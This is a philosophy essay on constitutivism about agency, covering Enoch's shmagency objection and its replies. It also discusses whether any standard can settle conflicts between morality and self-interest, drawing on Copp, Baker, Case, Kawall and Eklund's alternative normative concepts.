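Someone who moves chess pieces with no interest in checkmating her opponent is not really playing chess, even if all her moves are legal. Philosophers call the aim of checkmate *constitutive* of chess because it is part of what makes an activity chess. The aim also provides a standard for judging moves. If taking a bishop leads to mate in two and taking a pawn loses the queen, taking the bishop is the better move. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, gives the general principle that a thing is a good member of its kind if it conforms well to the standards constitutive of that kind.

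But a chess player can always stop playing. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) gives the example of a player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may still be the best move, but the player should get out. The rules of chess determine what counts as playing well, but people need some other reason to play at all.

Constitutivists say that action also has an aim, but that we can't give up acting the way we can give up chess. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) points out that they must show both that norms follow from the nature of agency (the capacity to act in response to reasons) and that being an agent is not optional.

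### Making sense to oneself

The philosopher David Velleman thinks that the aim of action is to understand oneself. He argues by analogy with belief. Belief aims at truth, so a reason to believe something is an indication that it is true. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he holds that nothing could count as a reason for acting unless action had a constitutive aim too.

When a woman goes upstairs and forgets what she came for, she usually stops until she remembers. Velleman would say she stops because she no longer understands what she is doing. He thinks a desire for such understanding plays a part in everything we do, alongside our other desires. As Paakkunainen explains, it influences which of those we decide to act on and how we fit them together.

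This gives Velleman a standard for judging ends. An action is better, as an action, the more it helps the agent understand what she is doing. Suppose a retired teacher wants to learn Welsh, which her grandmother spoke, and also has a sudden urge to take up motor racing, though she hates noise and has never cared about cars. She can easily explain to herself why she would study Welsh, but she would struggle to explain why she would race. By Velleman's standard, she has more reason to study Welsh.

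In *Symposium on How We Get Along*, Velleman says that an action must both make sense to the agent and be something the agent has some motive to do. If the teacher had no wish to learn Welsh, the fact that her grandmother spoke it would not make it worth learning. So the aim of self-understanding helps people choose among ends that already attract them, but the only end it supplies is self-understanding itself.

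Velleman hopes to get some way towards morality from this account of action. In *How We Get Along*, he compares people to improvising actors who play themselves. A waiter and a customer understand what they are doing partly because both know how restaurants work. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Velleman thinks agents therefore have reason to take part in a shared way of life, and he sees rational pressure towards ways of life with universality, transparency and mutuality. He calls practical reasoning "pro-moral" but does not claim that it requires anyone to act morally.

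Velleman is wise not to claim more. Nero knew that he was vengeful and afraid of his mother, so having her killed probably made sense to him, and sparing her might have puzzled him. Velleman could reply that Nero would have understood himself better if he had not had to deceive everyone around him. But that depends on what else Nero was like, and a consistent tyrant may understand himself quite well.

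The critic Clark doubts that all our actions share one aim. Someone looking for her keys aims to find her keys, and it would be odd for her also to have a general aim of finding whatever she looks for. Similarly, she might want each thing she does to make sense without having a general aim of doing what makes sense. If Clark is right, the teacher needs to understand her Welsh lessons while she is taking them, but she may have no lasting aim of self-understanding to organise her life around. Ally (2025) devotes a chapter in *Action, Reason and Will* to Velleman's link between acting and knowing oneself.

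### Overcoming resistance

Paul Katsafanas, in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), takes the aim of action from Nietzsche. He reads Nietzsche's "will to power" as the claim that people who pursue an end also want to meet obstacles on the way and overcome them. A climber who wants to reach a summit will usually refuse a lift in a helicopter, and a keen chess player is disappointed if her opponent resigns after six moves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

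1. Human actions come from drives, such as curiosity or aggression.
2. A desire for a particular thing ends when we get the thing. A drive is a lasting tendency towards some kind of activity, and it leads us to look for new objects when we have finished with the old ones.
3. So someone acting from a drive aims at the activity and not only at its result.
4. Aiming at such an activity involves aiming to encounter and overcome resistance.
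5. If an action aims at something, achieving it is a standard of success for that action and gives the agent a reason.
6. So everyone who acts has some reason to seek and overcome resistance.

The climber could not pursue resistance on its own, because she needs a summit to try to reach. Like Velleman's aim, this one applies to ends that people already have. A translator who cares equally about a difficult poem and an easy manual has more reason to choose the poem. The standard can also count against whole ideals of life. Katsafanas holds that we aim at resistance whenever we act, so someone who thinks the best life is one of comfort and rest approves of avoiding what he himself aims at. This gives him a reason to revise his ideal, though other reasons may outweigh it.

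Katsafanas gives action a second aim, which is that the agent approves of what she does and would still approve if she knew more about her motives. A man who gives to charity fails this standard if he would be ashamed to learn that he did it to humiliate his cousin.

The claim about resistance is plausible for climbing and chess but much less so for switching on a lamp. A man who wants to read in bed would prefer the switch not to stick. Katsafanas could reply that the resistance lies in the larger activity, such as getting through a hard book, but people also read easy books to help them fall asleep. Paakkunainen also argues that if having an aim is enough to give someone a reason, then all our other aims give us reasons too. The climber's desire to reach the summit would then give her a reason in the same way as her aim of overcoming resistance, so that aim would no longer have a special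 role in explaining where reasons come from.

### A being without the aim

David Enoch is the best-known critic of constitutivism. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he grants for the sake of argument that constitutivists are right about what action is. He then imagines a *shmagent*, a being very much like an agent but without the aim that makes something an agent. Told that she can't act without aiming to understand herself, the shmagent replies that she doesn't care about acting and is content to perform "shmactions", which are like actions but lack the aim. Constitutivists would then have to explain why she should be an agent.

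If someone asks why she should care about the aim of action, constitutivists who answer by appealing to that aim assume what she is questioning. If they give her some other reason, then not all reasons come from the nature of action, and they have abandoned their theory. Enoch concludes that we need a prior reason to care about the standards of action, just as we do with the standards of chess.

The grounding problem remains even if Velleman is right that we all pursue self-understanding, because someone can still ask whether it is worth pursuing.

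### Asking for a reason to be an agent

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency covers more than any other activity, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to give it up are all exercises of agency. Second, a chess player who wonders whether to keep playing has to consider matters outside the game, but someone who wonders whether to remain an agent is already exercising agency by weighing reasons. A shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is therefore taking part in the activity she claims not to care about. If she merely produced the same sounds without asking for a reason, she would not be posing a challenge.

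Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents. They fall asleep, and they can decide to have a general anaesthetic. But while they are deciding whether to have the anaesthetic, they are still guided by reasons.

Enoch suggested that the shmagent might be stuck in the game of agency and play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as her own. Ferrero finds it hard to see what this could mean. A prisoner forced at gunpoint to move chess pieces can merely pretend to play, because pretending is a different activity from playing chess, but pretending to act is still acting.

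He also considers whether an agent reasons in a circle when she uses the standards of agency to ask whether she should be an agent. He thinks the circle is harmless, because she is asking whether to let those standards guide her life, and the answer could be no. She is not trying to prove that they are the right standards for answering practical questions. That would make no more sense than asking whether the rules of chess, which determine which moves are valid, are themselves valid moves.

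Although this makes her question look like a real self-test, Ferrero notices that she could not act on a negative result. If she found that she had no reason to be an agent, she ought to stop responding to reasons at once, but stopping for that reason would itself be a response to a reason. A positive result would also have limited value, for the same reason that the stamp machine's approval of its own goal is weak evidence that stamps are worth making.

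Enoch (2011) answered in *Shmagency revisited* that being unable to avoid an activity gives nobody a reason to do it well. According to Flowerree's *Epistemic Schmagency?*, Enoch thinks that "because you already do it" is never a good answer to "why should I do it?". Paakkunainen illustrates the point with a game of stealing food from children. A man who can't stop playing this game still has no reason to steal the food.

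Enoch also denied that it matters whether a shmagent could ask the question. He compared her to a philosopher who argues, in a philosophy paper, that nobody should write philosophy papers. Writing the paper is inconsistent with her conclusion, but if her arguments are good, other philosophers still have reason to stop writing papers. Similarly, showing that the shmagent defeats herself by asking for a reason does not give her one.

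Flowerree thinks the rules of an activity often apply to us even if we have no reason to take part in it. A driver who can't remember why she is driving still ought to keep to the correct side of the road. That is true, but the example supports Enoch more than it supports constitutivists. She ought to keep to the correct side because she might otherwise hit someone, and that reason does not come from what it is to drive.

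According to *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler, 2019), Ferrero later defended his argument by saying that he never meant inescapability to explain why the norms of agency have authority. He uses it only to show that nobody can challenge agency from outside, and constitutivists must explain the authority of its norms in some other way. This answers the charge that he infers "we should" from "we can't help it". But it also means his argument gives us no positive reason to value self-understanding or the overcoming of resistance.

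### Thin and rich agency

Evan Tiffany accepts that people can't reason their way out of agency without exercising it, but he thinks constitutivists use two different ideas of agency. They explain why no one can opt out by appealing to a minimal capacity, such as the ability to act for reasons, but their account of what people should do relies on something much richer, such as an aim of self-understanding or a commitment to Kant's categorical imperative. Someone who can't escape the minimal capacity may still be able to escape the richer aim or commitment.

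Suppose a woman is choosing between an easy job and a demanding one. She considers the pay, the hours and her children, so she is weighing reasons, but it does not follow that she is looking for resistance to overcome.

Leffler replies that Tiffany begs the question. Constitutivists believe there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it includes the rich aim, so they will say the woman has the aim whether or not she is aware of it. Leffler is right that Tiffany can't just assume they are wrong. But Ferrero's argument shows only that anyone who asks for reasons can weigh them, so constitutivists need another argument to show that weighing reasons involves the rich aim.

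Ferrero comes close to saying this himself. He distinguishes the general *concept* of agency, which both sides share, from *conceptions* of it, such as Velleman's and Korsgaard's. He uses only the general concept to argue that agency is inescapable, and admits that this concept may be too thin to yield norms with much content. A particular conception looks more likely to yield such norms, but people can dispute Velleman's without ceasing to give and ask for reasons.

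### Reasons outside agency

Silverstein defends constitutivism without claiming that agency is inescapable. He compares agency to his office, which he can leave even though he must first do something in it, such as stand up. Likewise, agents can easily stop being agents, even if they have to act to do so deliberately.

Silverstein thinks it matters who would be asking for a reason. An agent who asks whether to remain an agent is asking an ordinary practical question, like a patient wondering whether to have a general anaesthetic or a soldier wondering whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Agents can use the norm of agency to answer such questions, and sometimes the answer will be to stop being an agent. For example, if all action aimed at pleasure, people might get more pleasure by deliberating less. Silverstein thinks a norm can keep its authority even if following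 it sometimes means no longer being subject to it.

He thinks we can't sensibly ask what reasons a being has if it is not an agent. Squirrels do many things but, on the theories he defends, never act for reasons, so nothing is a reason for a squirrel to act. A sleeper likewise has no reason to wake up. Inventing the word "shmaction" does not help, because we could just as easily say that rocks perform "ractions" and ask what reasons they have for those.

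Silverstein concludes that the norm gets its authority from what reasons are. On this view, being a reason for action simply means being related in the right way to the aim of action. If so, we need no further reason to care about this aim, and the norm based on it supports all other practical norms without needing support itself.

This gives constitutivists a stopping point, but it depends on the proposed identity between reasons and facts of this kind. That identity resembles the one Sinhababu proposes between pleasure and goodness, and we can test it the same way, by asking whether it fits what we already take to be reasons. A man with a migraine seems to have a reason to take an aspirin because his head hurts. On Velleman's theory, the pain gives him a reason because taking the aspirin would make sense to him. Most people would probably say instead that taking the aspirin makes sense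 because the pain is a reason to take it.

Flowerree thinks the dispute about whether the shmagent's question is intelligible ends in an impasse. Realists believe there can be reasons independent of agency, so they find the question intelligible. Constitutivists have already rejected such reasons, so they think the question rests on a mistake.

### Explaining reasons without a further reason

Paakkunainen thinks the shmagent's question is intelligible but irrelevant. She imagines a shmagent that can't act but can think about philosophy. After reading Enoch, it might well wonder whether agents have a reason to be agents, but in her view constitutivists don't need such a reason to exist.

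She compares reasons with colours. A hundred objects may be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, and explaining this does not require another red thing. Similarly, a hundred facts might be reasons because of how they relate to the aim of action, even if there is no further reason to have that aim.

Even if constitutivists found a reason to be an agent, it would not help them. If the reason came from the nature of agency, they would have to explain it the same way as every other reason. If it came from somewhere else, their account of where reasons come from would be incomplete.

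This is a strong reply to Enoch, because it shows he can't just assume that agency needs the kind of backing chess needs. Paakkunainen says that Enoch in effect conceded this in 2011. But, as she accepts, constitutivists still have to explain how the aim of action produces reasons when the aim of a food-stealing game does not. Until they do, someone who wants to justify self-understanding as a terminal value knows only that one objection to the attempt fails.

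Velleman offers such an explanation, but Paakkunainen rejects it. He says that "How does one win?" has no answer until we specify a game, and that a request for reasons likewise has no meaning until we specify a standard. In his view, a question about what to choose is a question within agency, so the standard must be the aim of agency. She objects that even in chess, the rules don't settle which move a player should make. If a player has bet her house on the game, keeping it is a good reason to prefer one move to another, and that reason doesn't come from the rules. Velleman assumes that questions about what to do are like the question of how to win, but he needs to show that they are.

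### Intelligent Martians

Leffler accepts that people who are already agents can't challenge agency from outside. He revives the objection by describing Martians who have never been agents in the constitutivist's sense. They are intelligent and well informed, and they can explain their choices to one another. Beliefs and desires produce all their behaviour, without anything like Kant's categorical imperative. According to Korsgaard's theory of agency, which Leffler uses as his example, the Martians do not act.

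But suppose a Martian with a painful injury notices that treatment would stop the pain, weighs this against the cost, and goes to a doctor. It certainly seems to have had a reason to go. If it did, Korsgaard's theory leaves some reasons unexplained, and Leffler thinks a theory that explained all reasons in the same way would be better. Silverstein's claim that only agents have reasons is plausible for squirrels, but much less plausible for Martians who deliberate.

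Korsgaard could say that the Martians have reasons of a different kind. Leffler finds this disingenuous, because we can always imagine Martians more like us. Korsgaard could also count them as agents, but then a commitment to Kant's principle would not be part of what it is to act.

The example is less effective against Velleman, because a being that plans its day and explains its choices probably wants to know what it is doing. To use it against him, we would have to imagine Martians who deliberate well but have no interest in understanding themselves, which is harder, though perhaps not impossible.

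Leffler also criticises constitutivists who base our reasons on an ideal form of agency that we may not have reached. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith holds that a person's reasons depend on what a perfectly functioning, fully coherent version of her would want, so she has those reasons even if she falls short of that ideal, and the same goes for a Martian. Leffler asks why she should listen to her ideal self instead of a slightly less perfect one, which he calls "shmideal". The less perfect self may be good enough, just as a knife can cut bread without being perfectly sharp.

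Leffler imagines an adviser who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are incoherent, so the adviser isn't ideal. But the adviser likes bolognese better than all three, so he will always recommend it, and the incoherence never affects his advice about dinner. Leffler thinks Smith has not shown why such an adviser's desires couldn't give us reasons too. He concludes that constitutivists need a version that avoids these problems, not that constitutivism is false.

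### The cost of a richer aim

If constitutivists counted everyone who deliberates as an agent, they could include Leffler's Martians and would be less vulnerable to Tiffany's objection. But the aim of action would then have less content. Paakkunainen mentions an intermediate view, on which agents only have to be disposed to take the means to their ends. The following table compares several candidates.

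| What agency involves | Who might lack it | What follows about ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing reasons | A squirrel | Nothing, until we know what counts as a reason |
| Taking the means to one's ends | Someone who wants things but never does anything about them | No end is better than another, but neglecting the means is a fault |
| Making sense to oneself (Velleman) | A being that deliberates without curiosity about itself | Ends that fit a person's other motives are better |
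| Overcoming resistance (Katsafanas) | Someone who prefers things to be easy | Demanding ends are better, other things being equal |
| Following Kant's categorical imperative (Korsgaard) | Leffler's Martians | Ends that conflict with the imperative are ruled out |

A hedonist and a lover of honour can both weigh reasons and take the means to their ends, so neither capacity gives them grounds for choosing between pleasure and honour. They can probably both make sense to themselves as well. Katsafanas's standard might favour honour if it is harder to achieve, but his claim that everyone who acts is looking for resistance is easier to doubt. A man who spends his evenings in the bath with a detective novel can say that he isn't looking for any. If Katsafanas answers that the man is then not fully acting, the man can reply that he is happy with what he is doing, whether or not it counts as full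 action.

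## Choosing between standards of value

By Katsafanas's standard, the man in the bath would do better with a harder book, but by the standard of his own comfort he is already doing well. Morality and self-interest can conflict in the same way. Each is a standard that ranks actions by its own terminal value, which is roughly everyone's good for morality and one's own good for self-interest. A person may know how her options rank by both standards and still ask which standard to follow.

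*The Ring of Gyges* (Copp 1997) discusses the choice between standards using a story from Plato. Gyges, a shepherd, finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he could use it to kill the king of Lydia and take his place. Suppose that nobody would catch him and that he would enjoy being king. Then he ought to kill the king according to self-interest, but morally he ought not to. Gyges may want to know what he ought to do *simpliciter*, meaning what he ought to do full stop, and not just according to self-interest or morality.

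### Ranking the standards

Copp thinks that in a conflict like this there is nothing Gyges ought simpliciter to do. An answer would require a supreme standard, and he argues that there can't be one:

1. Suppose that some standard S is more important than every other standard.
2. Nothing is important except by some standard. So there must be an authoritative standard R by which S is the most important.
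3. If R is S itself, then S comes first only by its own criteria. But morality also comes first by moral criteria, and self-interest by the criteria of self-interest.
4. If R is a different standard, its ranking decides the matter only if R is the most important standard. Then S is not, which contradicts the first step.

R and S might instead be equally important. Copp replies that some third standard would then have to make them equal, and we could ask how important that standard is.

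The philosopher Owen McLeod denies that the last step leads to a contradiction, because R is a standard for judging standards and S is a standard for judging actions. A jury can be the highest authority on who is the best pianist in the country even if none of its members plays as well as the winner. But Brown (2023) notes in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter* that the argument still leads to a regress, since we can ask what gives R its authority and then ask the same question about each answer.

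Baker argues in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter* that the second step is mistaken, because S could be supreme without anything making it so. Some realists already think that nothing explains why certain facts are reasons, and they can easily add that nothing explains why certain reasons matter most. This keeps the idea of a supreme standard from being contradictory, but it doesn't help Gyges, because an egoist can claim that self-interest is supreme and that nothing explains why, and a moralist can claim the same for morality.

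### Too many oughts

Baker rejects Copp's argument but is even more sceptical than Copp. Gyges's problem is that he has too many oughts, so Baker asks how another one could help. Suppose that Gyges ought simpliciter to kill the king. Morally he still ought not to, and now he has three oughts to reconcile instead of two.

The new ought would help if it outranked the others. Philosophers say that it "overrides" or "trumps" them, or that it has more "authority" or "force". Baker objects that these are metaphors and asks what they stand for. If they mean that Gyges ought to heed this ought rather than the others, we need to know which sense of "ought" that claim uses. By the standard of self-interest, he ought to heed self-interest. If the claim is that he ought *simpliciter* to heed the new ought, we have used the phrase to explain itself. If the metaphors mean only that this ought will in fact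 move him to act, a strong enough desire would have the same authority.

A common suggestion is that the ought simpliciter depends on all the relevant considerations, whereas other oughts depend on only some of them. But two advisers can take all the considerations into account, weigh them differently and recommend different actions. We could require each adviser to weigh everything as it ought to be weighed, but then we need to know which "ought" this is.

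Baker finds one definition that avoids these problems. On this definition, moral reasons and reasons of self-interest belong to a single stock of reasons, and we ought simpliciter to do whatever the whole stock favours. If the stock excludes reasons of etiquette, we haven't explained why the ought simpliciter outranks the ought of etiquette, which doesn't depend on any part of the stock. If the stock includes them, it must also include reasons from every other social convention. The Mafia's code would then give a mafioso some genuine reason to torture an informer to death, even if he had come to hate the Mafia. Baker thinks this is so hard to believe that the definition can't describe a concept we use.

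The most serious difficulty for Baker is that people do seem to ask what they ought to do, full stop. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a sick man, Alfred, whose only cure tastes awful. He asks whether he really ought to take it. Telling him only that he ought to as far as his health is concerned, but not as far as enjoyment is concerned, would be absurd, and he would probably just repeat the question.

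Baker replies that Alfred may be looking for a consideration that will move him. When we ask a friend to suggest a restaurant, we may have no standard in mind and just hope she names a place that appeals to us. Some requests for advice are like this. But Alfred may follow his friend's advice with enthusiasm and wonder a week later whether it was good. He can't be looking for something to move him then, because he has already taken the medicine.

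Brown also rejects Baker's scepticism. He denies that the moral ought and the ought of self-interest ever competed to direct what Gyges does. On his view, a person commits herself to doing something only by judging that she ought simpliciter to do it, and judging that she morally ought to do it is not enough. So the ought simpliciter is not a third competitor, because only it has this role.

This is a good explanation of how another ought could help, but it describes what the judgement does without showing which actions it is true of. An egoist can use "ought simpliciter" in Brown's way to commit himself to killing the king, and a moralist can use it in the same way to commit himself to sparing him.

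Baker thinks people settle conflicts between standards of value by taking sides, an idea he gets from Tiffany. A Vancouver Canucks fan can be loyal to the team without believing that some deep truth about the universe makes it better than the Toronto Maple Leafs. Someone can be loyal to morality in the same way. Baker says philosophers have no special answer for Gyges if he understands what morality requires and asks "So what?"

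### A third option for Gyges

Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, argues against what he calls normative pluralism, a position that Copp, Tiffany and Baker share. Pluralists think that there are several irreducible standards, that these can conflict, and that no further standard determines what we ought to do simpliciter.

Case asks pluralists which standards give us reasons. If every consistent standard does, then so does the constitution of an imaginary Satanic Grave Robbers Society. Each standard also has an opposite, as etiquette has rudeness, so there will be reasons for and against everything, and no discovery could change the balance. Case thinks this amounts to having no reasons at all. He compares it to Burmese independence campaigners calling one another "Thakin", or "master", a title that British officers had demanded for themselves, since nobody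 is a master if everyone is. A pluralist could say that only the standards a person has sided with give her reasons. But then her own attitudes determine all her reasons, which Case does not count as pluralism.

If only some standards give us reasons, pluralists have to explain what is special about those standards. Copp says that they help people deal with problems humans face. Morality, for example, makes it easier to live together peacefully. Tiffany objects that a group of anarchists who despised security would have a different list of problems. Case adds that if a "problem" is whatever makes most people anxious, it is unclear why problems should determine which standards give us reasons. If a problem is instead something people ought to solve, we again have to ask which "ought" this is.

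Case then gives Gyges a third option. Suppose the king is about to retire and the Lydians will choose his successor by holding a magic contest, with no rule against magic rings. Gyges can become king without hurting anyone. Case gives these illustrative scores:

| | Stay a shepherd | Seize the throne | Win the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | −1,000 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Morality | +1,000 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

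Most people would say that Gyges ought to enter the contest, even though it is no better than seizing the throne by the standard of self-interest and no better than staying a shepherd by the standard of morality. This "ought" seems to take both standards into account, and pluralists deny that any such "ought" exists. Case thinks we would make the same choice if the standards were labelled X and Y and we knew only that both were genuine sources of reasons.

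This does seem to show that Gyges ought simpliciter to enter the contest. Copp nearly conceded this in a note to his own paper, where he allowed that an option favoured by all the special standards may be best simpliciter. But the principle behind Case's verdict is weak. It recommends an option only if it is no worse than any alternative by any standard and better than each by at least one. Without the contest, we return to the conflict Copp began with, in which each option is better by one standard and worse by the other, so the principle recommends neither.

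Case notes that pluralists could retreat to the view that there is something we ought simpliciter to do when the standards agree, but that either option is permissible when they conflict. He replies, following Dale Dorsey, that it would be strange if every conflict ended in a tie. In Peter Singer's example, someone can save a drowning child but will get his clothes wet. It seems absurd to say only that he morally ought to save the child and that, as far as his interest goes, he ought not to.

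Mathias Sagdahl replies for the pluralists that it is generally in our interest to be the kind of person who saves the child, so the standards agree. He also suggests that someone who must either pay $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die may reasonably choose either. Case asks whether he would say the same if the price were $3,000.

Probably few people would. But to explain why the lives outweigh the $3,000, we have to compare a moral gain with a loss to oneself, and the table doesn't let us do this because each row has its own unit. A moral gain of 1,000 may be worth more or less than a personal loss of 1,000, just as 1,000 yen may be worth more or less than 1,000 units of another currency. We need an exchange rate. That would be a standard for ranking standards, and Copp would ask what gives it authority.

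### Morality and a rival to it

A normative realist may hope to avoid these difficulties by appealing to facts. If killing the king is simply wrong, whatever anyone thinks or wants, then Gyges doesn't have to choose his loyalties as a hockey fan might. Kawall (2005), in *Moral Realism and Arbitrariness*, grants that there are such facts but argues that following them would still be arbitrary.

Kawall begins with an old objection to the view that God's commands make actions right. If God had no reason to forbid killing, he might as well have commanded it, and it is unclear why anyone should obey him, except out of prudence. Kawall points out that the realist's moral facts have no deeper explanation either. The realist Russ Shafer-Landau accepts this, and says that moral laws may not need a lawmaker, just as the laws of physics don't.

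Kawall worries less about the lack of explanation than about the choice between standards it leaves us with. Suppose morality determines how generous a person is by how much she gives, how often, and how willingly. A rival system, which he calls morality*, determines how generous* she is by giving a little more weight to how often she gives and a little less to how much. Being generous is morally better and being generous* is morally* better, so each system favors its own standard. Kawall thinks any reason realists could give for preferring morality to morality* would already assume morality.

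Realists can object that nobody can explain why the laws of physics are as they are, yet we do not call it arbitrary to respect them. They are genuine facts, and a speeding bus will injure even someone who doubts them. Kawall replies that we have no choice about whether to obey physical laws. If we could choose to live under cartoon physics, in which people can walk off a cliff safely as long as they don't look down, it would make sense to ask why ordinary physics was the better choice. We can choose whether to act morally, so it makes sense to ask why morality is better than its rivals.

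The bus example seems to support Kawall in another way. The laws of physics determine what will happen to a man who steps in front of a bus, but they give him a reason to stay on the pavement only if being hit would be bad for him.

Kawall considers several other ways in which facts might guide us:

- *We want true beliefs.* Someone can truly believe that torturing cats is wrong and go on doing it. There are also truths about what morality* requires, and the desire for truth gives us no reason to follow one set rather than the other.
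- *Moral properties may be unlike any others.* Kawall imagines that right actions have little haloes and that no other actions do. We could still ask why haloes should matter to us.
- *Moral facts may naturally attract us.* A porch light naturally attracts moths, but a gifted moth might wonder why they were all flying towards it.

Shafer-Landau gives the most direct answer by claiming that moral facts are reasons in themselves. He compares them to the fact that two and two are four, which he says gives us a reason to believe it whatever our goals are. Kawall replies that this reason comes from the nature of belief, which aims at truth. Action does not aim at moral rightness in the same way, since a guitarist may properly tune his guitar just to improve the sound.

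But Shafer-Landau doesn't need the comparison with belief. He can say, as realists can say to Korsgaard, that a stranger's hunger just is a reason to feed him and that nobody needs a further reason to heed it. A follower of morality* may reply that he has reasons*. Realists will say that reasons* are not reasons, and the follower can correctly answer that the realists' reasons are not reasons*.

### A community with another "ought"

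Matti Eklund made this standoff the central problem of his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), he sets it out again by imagining a community whose word "ought" plays the same role in their lives as ours does in ours. When they decide they ought to do something, they are usually moved to do it, and they blame people who don't. But their word applies to different actions, so we can write it as "ought*".

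Suppose our word "ought" applies to whatever does the most good for everyone, and their word "ought*" applies to whatever best preserves a person's honour. A man discovers that his friend cheated him at cards. We say that he ought to let it go, and they say that he ought* to challenge the friend to a duel. Both statements are true, just as an American can truly say that football players may throw the ball to one another and someone from England can truly deny it, because they are talking about different games.

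The duellists are harder to dismiss than someone who merely plays by different rules. McPherson, in his review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, explains that if a bad man were only following the rules of some horrible game, we could criticise him for playing it. But the duellists use "ought*" to decide what to do, including which games to play. If we tell one of them that he ought not to have fought, he can reply, correctly, that he ought* to have. He can answer each of our criticisms with a matching one in his own terms, and neither of us needs to be wrong about any fact.

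We would like to ask which word should guide us, but there seems to be no good way to put the question:

- *In our terms.* We can ask which word we ought to use. The answer is presumably "ought", because if we used "ought*" we would fight duels, and we ought not to fight duels.
- *In their terms.* We can ask which word we ought* to use. By the same reasoning, the answer is presumably "ought*".
- *In neutral terms.* We can ask which word is older, or simpler, or more widespread. These questions may have clear answers, but someone who knows the answers can still wonder which word to be guided by.

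We can only presume the answers in the first two cases, because we may sometimes have reason to replace a concept by its own standard. If using "ought*" somehow did more good than using "ought", we ought to use "ought*". The stamp machine might switch to making coins for a similar reason. Our reason for switching would still depend on what we ought to do, so it would not give us a neutral way to ask the question.

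Copp asked how any standard could rank above morality and self-interest. Eklund's problem arises even if some standard does rank above them. If Gyges ought simpliciter to spare the king, there may be a rival concept, ought simpliciter*, that has the same role in deliberation and by which he ought simpliciter* to kill the king.

Eklund doesn't think this refutes realism. A realist can say that there are facts about what we ought to do, other facts about what we ought* to do, and nothing more to ask. He suspects that this may be his own view. The problem is for *ardent realists*, who believe that reality itself favours some actions over others. Eklund admits that this description is metaphorical, and McPherson finds it somewhat opaque. But many people who want a terminal value justified seem to want something like it. They want to know that honour is not the right thing to live for, not just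 that it is wrong in their own vocabulary and right* in someone else's.

### Whether there could be such a community

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that two words with the role of "ought" could apply to different actions. The role of "and" is to let us infer "it is cold and it is wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and to let us infer each part from the combined sentence. Perhaps any word with this role must mean what "and" means. If the role of "ought" similarly determined which actions it applied to, the duellists could not exist as Eklund describes them.

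This may not give ardent realists what they want. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, imagines a word that follows the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterwards. These rules also determine what the word means, but nobody would think that reality favours using it. So even if the role of "ought" leaves only one possible meaning, reality may not favour using a word with that role.

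Eklund adds that another community might have no word quite like "ought" and might instead use a set of concepts with slightly different roles that lead its members to act very differently. We could then ask which set to use, but we would have the same trouble stating the question.

In *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, a master's thesis at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Spiller (2026) argues that Eklund relies on an unstated assumption about how normative concepts differ from one another, which Spiller calls the Fragility Assumption. He argues that on some serious views of normative concepts, this assumption is false and the supposed alternatives to our concepts are not alternatives. Eklund therefore has to defend the assumption before his challenge poses a real problem for realists.

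On one view with this result, anyone who uses a word to decide what to do, and to praise and blame, has the concept of ought, however they apply it. The duellists would then disagree with us about what a man ought to do when a friend cheats him, much as hedonists and pluralists disagree about what is good, and at least one community would be mistaken. This is a natural way to describe people who fight duels, but it requires an account of what makes the concept apply to the same actions in both communities, and that account would have to show that the duellists, not we, misapply it.

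### Defining a privileged concept

Lau (2022), in *How to choose normative concepts*, thinks we should separate the question of whether some normative concepts are privileged, in the sense that reality favours them, from the question of which concepts to adopt. Ardent realists hope that answering one would settle the other.

He thinks their best hope for explaining privilege is a definition like that of water as H₂O, which is not circular and doesn't change the subject. But chemists had samples of water and could split them into hydrogen and oxygen, so they knew what they were trying to define and how to test a proposal. We have no comparable way of picking out privileged concepts. Lau imagines two groups who must take the objects with an unknown normative property out of a bag of cubes and spheres. One group takes the cubes and the other takes the spheres, and neither can explain what shape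 has to do with the property.

Lau argues that even if someone found a satisfactory definition, we might still not know which concepts to adopt. On one traditional view, a fact settles what to do only for someone with a suitable aim. For example, the fact that there is ice cream in the fridge settles what to do for someone who craves it. The fact that "ought" is privileged would then settle which concepts to adopt only for people who aimed to use privileged concepts, and few people have ever had that aim. Realists could say instead that action has a built-in aim, but they would have to answer Enoch's objection about shmagents and show that using privileged concepts serves that aim. None of the aims that constitutivists have proposed seems to have much to do with using privileged concepts.

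Lau has no decisive argument against ardent realism, but he thinks it may "die a death by a thousand cuts". He finds one version reasonable, that of the *satisfied* ardent realist, who believes that her concepts are privileged and accepts that she can't prove this from neutral ground. She has some support for her belief if her concepts work well, form a coherent whole, and have a respectable origin. Lau acknowledges that she must use her own concepts to judge what is respectable.

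This is probably as much as an ardent realist can claim. Like a foundationalist, she may have a justification that she can't show to anyone else. The duellists can be satisfied too. Their concepts may be just as coherent, and if they learned them from men who died bravely, they will consider that a respectable origin.

### Expressing approval

Expressivists hold that moral judgements primarily express attitudes, such as approval, rather than describe anything. They might seem able to avoid Eklund's problem, because they don't begin with two sets of facts. Some expressivists also want to say that our values are objectively better than others, and Eklund (2026) considers whether their theory helps them say this.

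Camil Golub argues that it does. If the other community's concepts don't compete with ours, we can ignore them. If they do, the question of who is right is an ordinary moral question, which we can answer with ordinary moral arguments. For example, we can describe what duels do to widows and children, and conclude that the duellists' claims are false.

Eklund asks what would make our claims true and the duellists' false. One answer is that the world is that way, but realists can say this too, and may be in a better position to. Another is that the role of "ought" determines which actions it applies to, but realists can also say that, and it faces the same difficulties as before. Some expressivists say instead that calling a moral claim true just repeats it. But then calling our claims true only expresses our approval again, and the duellists can do the same with theirs.

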